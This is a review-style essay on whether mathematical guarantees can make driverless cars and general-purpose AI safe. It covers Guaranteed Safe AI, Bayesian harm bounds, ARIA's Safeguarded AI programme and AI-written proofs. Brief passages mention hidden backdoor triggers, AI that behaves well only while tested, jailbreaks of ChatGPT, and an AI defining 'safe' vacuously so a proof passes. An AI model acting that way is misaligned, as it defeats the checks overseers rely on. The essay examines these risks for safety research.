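Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The human figures also include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo accepts that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Raw crash counts, on the other hand, can make Waymo look less safe. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in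 Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

A more serious objection is that all the cars can share a fault. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a bad software update can put the same mistake into thousands of cars overnight, and past crash rates do not bound that risk. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars have been much safer than the average driver where they operate, but whether it supports claims about the next release depends on how well Waymo checks the software first.

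Proof could cover part of the driving task. In 2017, researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules for safe distances and proved that a car following them would not cause a collision if other road users behaved within stated limits. The proof assumes that the car correctly locates all other road users. The rules also cannot prevent some crashes, such as another driver running into the back of a car waiting at a red light. Front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

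A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how hard it is to specify even the fallback. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, as it was designed to do after a side impact, and dragged her about 20 feet.

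## Can the guarantees extend to general-purpose AI?

Engineers struggled to specify what a driverless car should do after a collision, even though the car has only one task. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs, has no fixed task or surroundings, and nobody can list all the harm it might do. Some researchers still want such systems to have guarantees as strong as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

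### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a plan for extending guarantees to general-purpose AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They doubt that testing can ever be enough. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that testers have almost no chance of finding. A system that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only during tests.

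Their plan has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces checkable evidence that the AI meets the specification in the world model. These parts correspond to the uncertainty set, specification and certificate in the earlier sections. The AI can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output, as a runtime filter does, instead of the network that produced it.

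The best guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts as a guarantee. So does an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time grows, but it is much weaker, because stopping too early may give a bound that is far too low, as can happen with value iteration.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

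| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges follow their intuitions |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for properties that are easy to formalise |
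| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI, with every part audited by people |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

They think the models that engineers write by hand for aircraft controllers can reach level 4 or 5. For an AI that deals with people or the world economy, they expect that the model will often have to come from machine learning, which would usually put it at level 2 or 3.

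### Uncertainty about the world model

The world model is supposed to include uncertainty about which theory is correct. It assigns probabilities to the theories when there are grounds for judging how likely each one is (*Bayesian* uncertainty). When there are no such grounds, it lists the possibilities, and the guarantee must hold for all of them (*Knightian* uncertainty), as with the wind in the first section.

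Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second treatment for people, whose behaviour is too complex for a model that is both accurate and understandable. The model would give a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for all of them. This is sound but can be extremely conservative. If the set includes a reader who would misuse any answer, the verifier has to reject every answer.

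They also give a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps then meets it in the real world with probability at least

**(1 − ε)ⁿ.**

For an agent that takes 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 gives only a 37% chance of a run without a modelling error. Raising that chance to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting that ε with data would take about 300,000 steps without a modelling error, and those steps would have to resemble the agent's later ones. They may not, because an agent that searches for plans the verifier will accept tends to find plans for which the model is too optimistic, as the route planner in the first section did.

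### Making the AI supply the proof

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that proof is the only way people can be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI). However intelligent an AI is, it cannot prove a false statement or do something mathematically impossible. People could therefore require an AI they do not understand to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. Finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy, as with the proof checkers for neural network verifiers.

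In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. A neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into a Python program. The program was then proved, using the verification language Dafny, to add any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof is about the program, so a user gets the guarantee only by running the program instead of the network. Tegmark also thinks the law should forbid AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them.

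The argument about mathematical falsehoods is correct, but it does not cover true theorems about an inaccurate model. An AI could prove that a plan is harmless by using a model that omits the harm the plan would cause.

### Bounding harm across many theories

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues try to bound the risk without knowing which model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), they start with a list of theories about the world and give each theory i a prior weight P(i), its probability before any data. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the theories that predicted them best. Let wᵢ be the current weight of theory i, let hᵢ be the probability of harm it predicts for a proposed action, and let i* be the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for all actions:

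**true probability of harm ≤ (largest value of wᵢhᵢ over all theories) / (δP(i*)).**

The proof has three steps:

1. Data from the real world rarely count heavily against the true theory. The probability that its weight ever falls below δP(i*) is at most δ.
2. If its weight stays above that level, dividing the weight by δP(i*) gives at least 1. Multiplying the true probability of harm by this ratio therefore cannot lower it.
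3. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the bound uses the theory with the largest wᵢhᵢ. The true theory is on the list, so its own value cannot be larger.

Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1% and δ is 5%, so δP(i*) is 0.0005. If some theory with a current weight of 0.001 predicts a 50% chance of harm, the bound is 100%. Certifying a risk of at most 1% requires wᵢhᵢ to be no more than five in a million for every theory.

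A second version discards every theory whose weight is below a cutoff and takes the highest probability of harm predicted by any remaining theory as the bound. This bound holds with the same confidence if the cutoff is below δP(i*). In the example, it falls from 100% to 50% if no other remaining theory predicts a higher risk. The bound is the worst-case risk over an uncertainty set selected using Bayes' rule.

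Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list and need a lower limit on its prior weight. A longer list is more likely to contain the truth but leaves less prior weight for each theory, which weakens the bound. Exact Bayesian calculations are also infeasible for a rich list of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate them, but if a network misses the most alarming theory, its risk estimate will be too low.

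### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings behind a "gatekeeper" that requires mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only this way. Candidate applications include energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists over a dozen theory teams, several of which have finished. Alessandro Abate, a co-author of several of the robust planning papers described earlier, leads an active team working on formal certification of AI agents.

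In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for writing models and proofs. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof.

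ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat services, but its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight new projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure, including code on millions of Android devices and software that confines AI agents.

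The results for physical systems are still early. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun testing applications with companies. Ammann plans to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

ARIA changed its plan before trying the original at full scale, so the change is not evidence that the original was technically impossible. But most of the new funding is for work on guarantees about software, which are much easier to state than guarantees about what a general-purpose AI does to the world.

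### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, getting models and data accurate enough for strong guarantees would be very difficult. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biological harm in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares what a proof would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown.

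Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. Even a perfect model of physics, they write, would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They offer three replies:

- The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee.
- An AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
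- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The first reply is right, but a guarantee can become too weak to be useful, like the 100% bound above. The second is less convincing. To cause harm deliberately, an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a certificate has to cover everything that could go wrong. An AI can also do harm through incompetence, without an accurate model of anything. The third reply is a good reason to write models down, since others can then criticise them, but writing them down does not make them accurate.

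Omohundro replied to Dickson, agreeing with most of his specific points but drawing a different conclusion, because he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI that is much better at mathematics. These changes would make proofs more necessary and easier to find, but they would not supply the missing biological knowledge.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to formalise a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

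They propose using substitutes that are easier to define. For an AI that designs medicines, a specification could limit how dangerous the molecules may be. Several specifications can apply at once, and the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from public deliberation. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

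Such substitutes work best when the task is narrow. A laboratory could allow an AI to make only molecules on an approved list. This rule requires no definition of harm, but it also rules out new medicines. A general-purpose assistant limited to a short list of permitted answers would not be useful, and a looser rule may fail to cover some harms, as the A320's landing rules failed to cover the wet runway.

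### What does a proof about software leave out?

A program can do exactly what its designers proved it would do and still cause harm. An email program that provably never crashes can deliver a fraudulent message, and a chatbot running on flawless software can persuade someone to stop taking their medication. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks relying on verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

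Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include a world model, which lets a specification refer to outcomes as well as outputs. This answer is coherent but depends on the model whose accuracy Dickson doubts. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that an AI's computations endanger people only if they lead to harmful actions, so precise "guardrails" can restrict the actions. This works well for actions that pass through a controllable channel, as with file operations in the filter for software agents, but poorly for conversation, where the same sentence can help one reader and harm another.

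ARIA is now taking another approach, using proofs to protect the systems that an AI might attack. These proofs need not describe the AI. In an American military research programme called HACMS, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. A similarly hardened power grid would be safer whether the attacker was a person or an AI.

### Proofs written by AI

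Another objection, until recently, was that proofs take too much skilled labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026).

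The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project replaced each test with the property that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An attacker therefore can't find an input under 64 MB that causes one of these failures, however long they search, which no number of passed tests could guarantee.

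People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models particularly well, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model must then try again. The project therefore largely resolves the objection about labour, at least for properties of this kind.

The proofs still depend on a model of the computer, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, which is far more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. Such work narrows the gap between model and system for software. But processors follow published rules that engineers designed, so success in modeling them is little evidence that anyone can model patients or economies.

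A proof also covers only what its specification states, so a library proven never to crash can still return the wrong answer. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but Ammann reaches the same conclusion.

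When an AI writes the specification as well as the proof, a new kind of error becomes likely, in which a valid proof doesn't establish what people wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separately checks whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proved statement refers to the specification, and whether the specification expresses what people wanted. Suppose a program's output must be "safe", and the AI defines "safe" as a condition that is always true. The proof passes the first two checks but fails the third, because every program would meet that definition, including unsafe ones.

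AI can help with the third check by looking for strange cases that a specification allows, and it can help write world models. But neither task has an equivalent of the proof checker, which can reject an invalid proof without anyone running the system. If a world model misrepresents how patients respond to insulin, every proof based on it can still pass the checker, and only evidence from patients can reveal the mistake.
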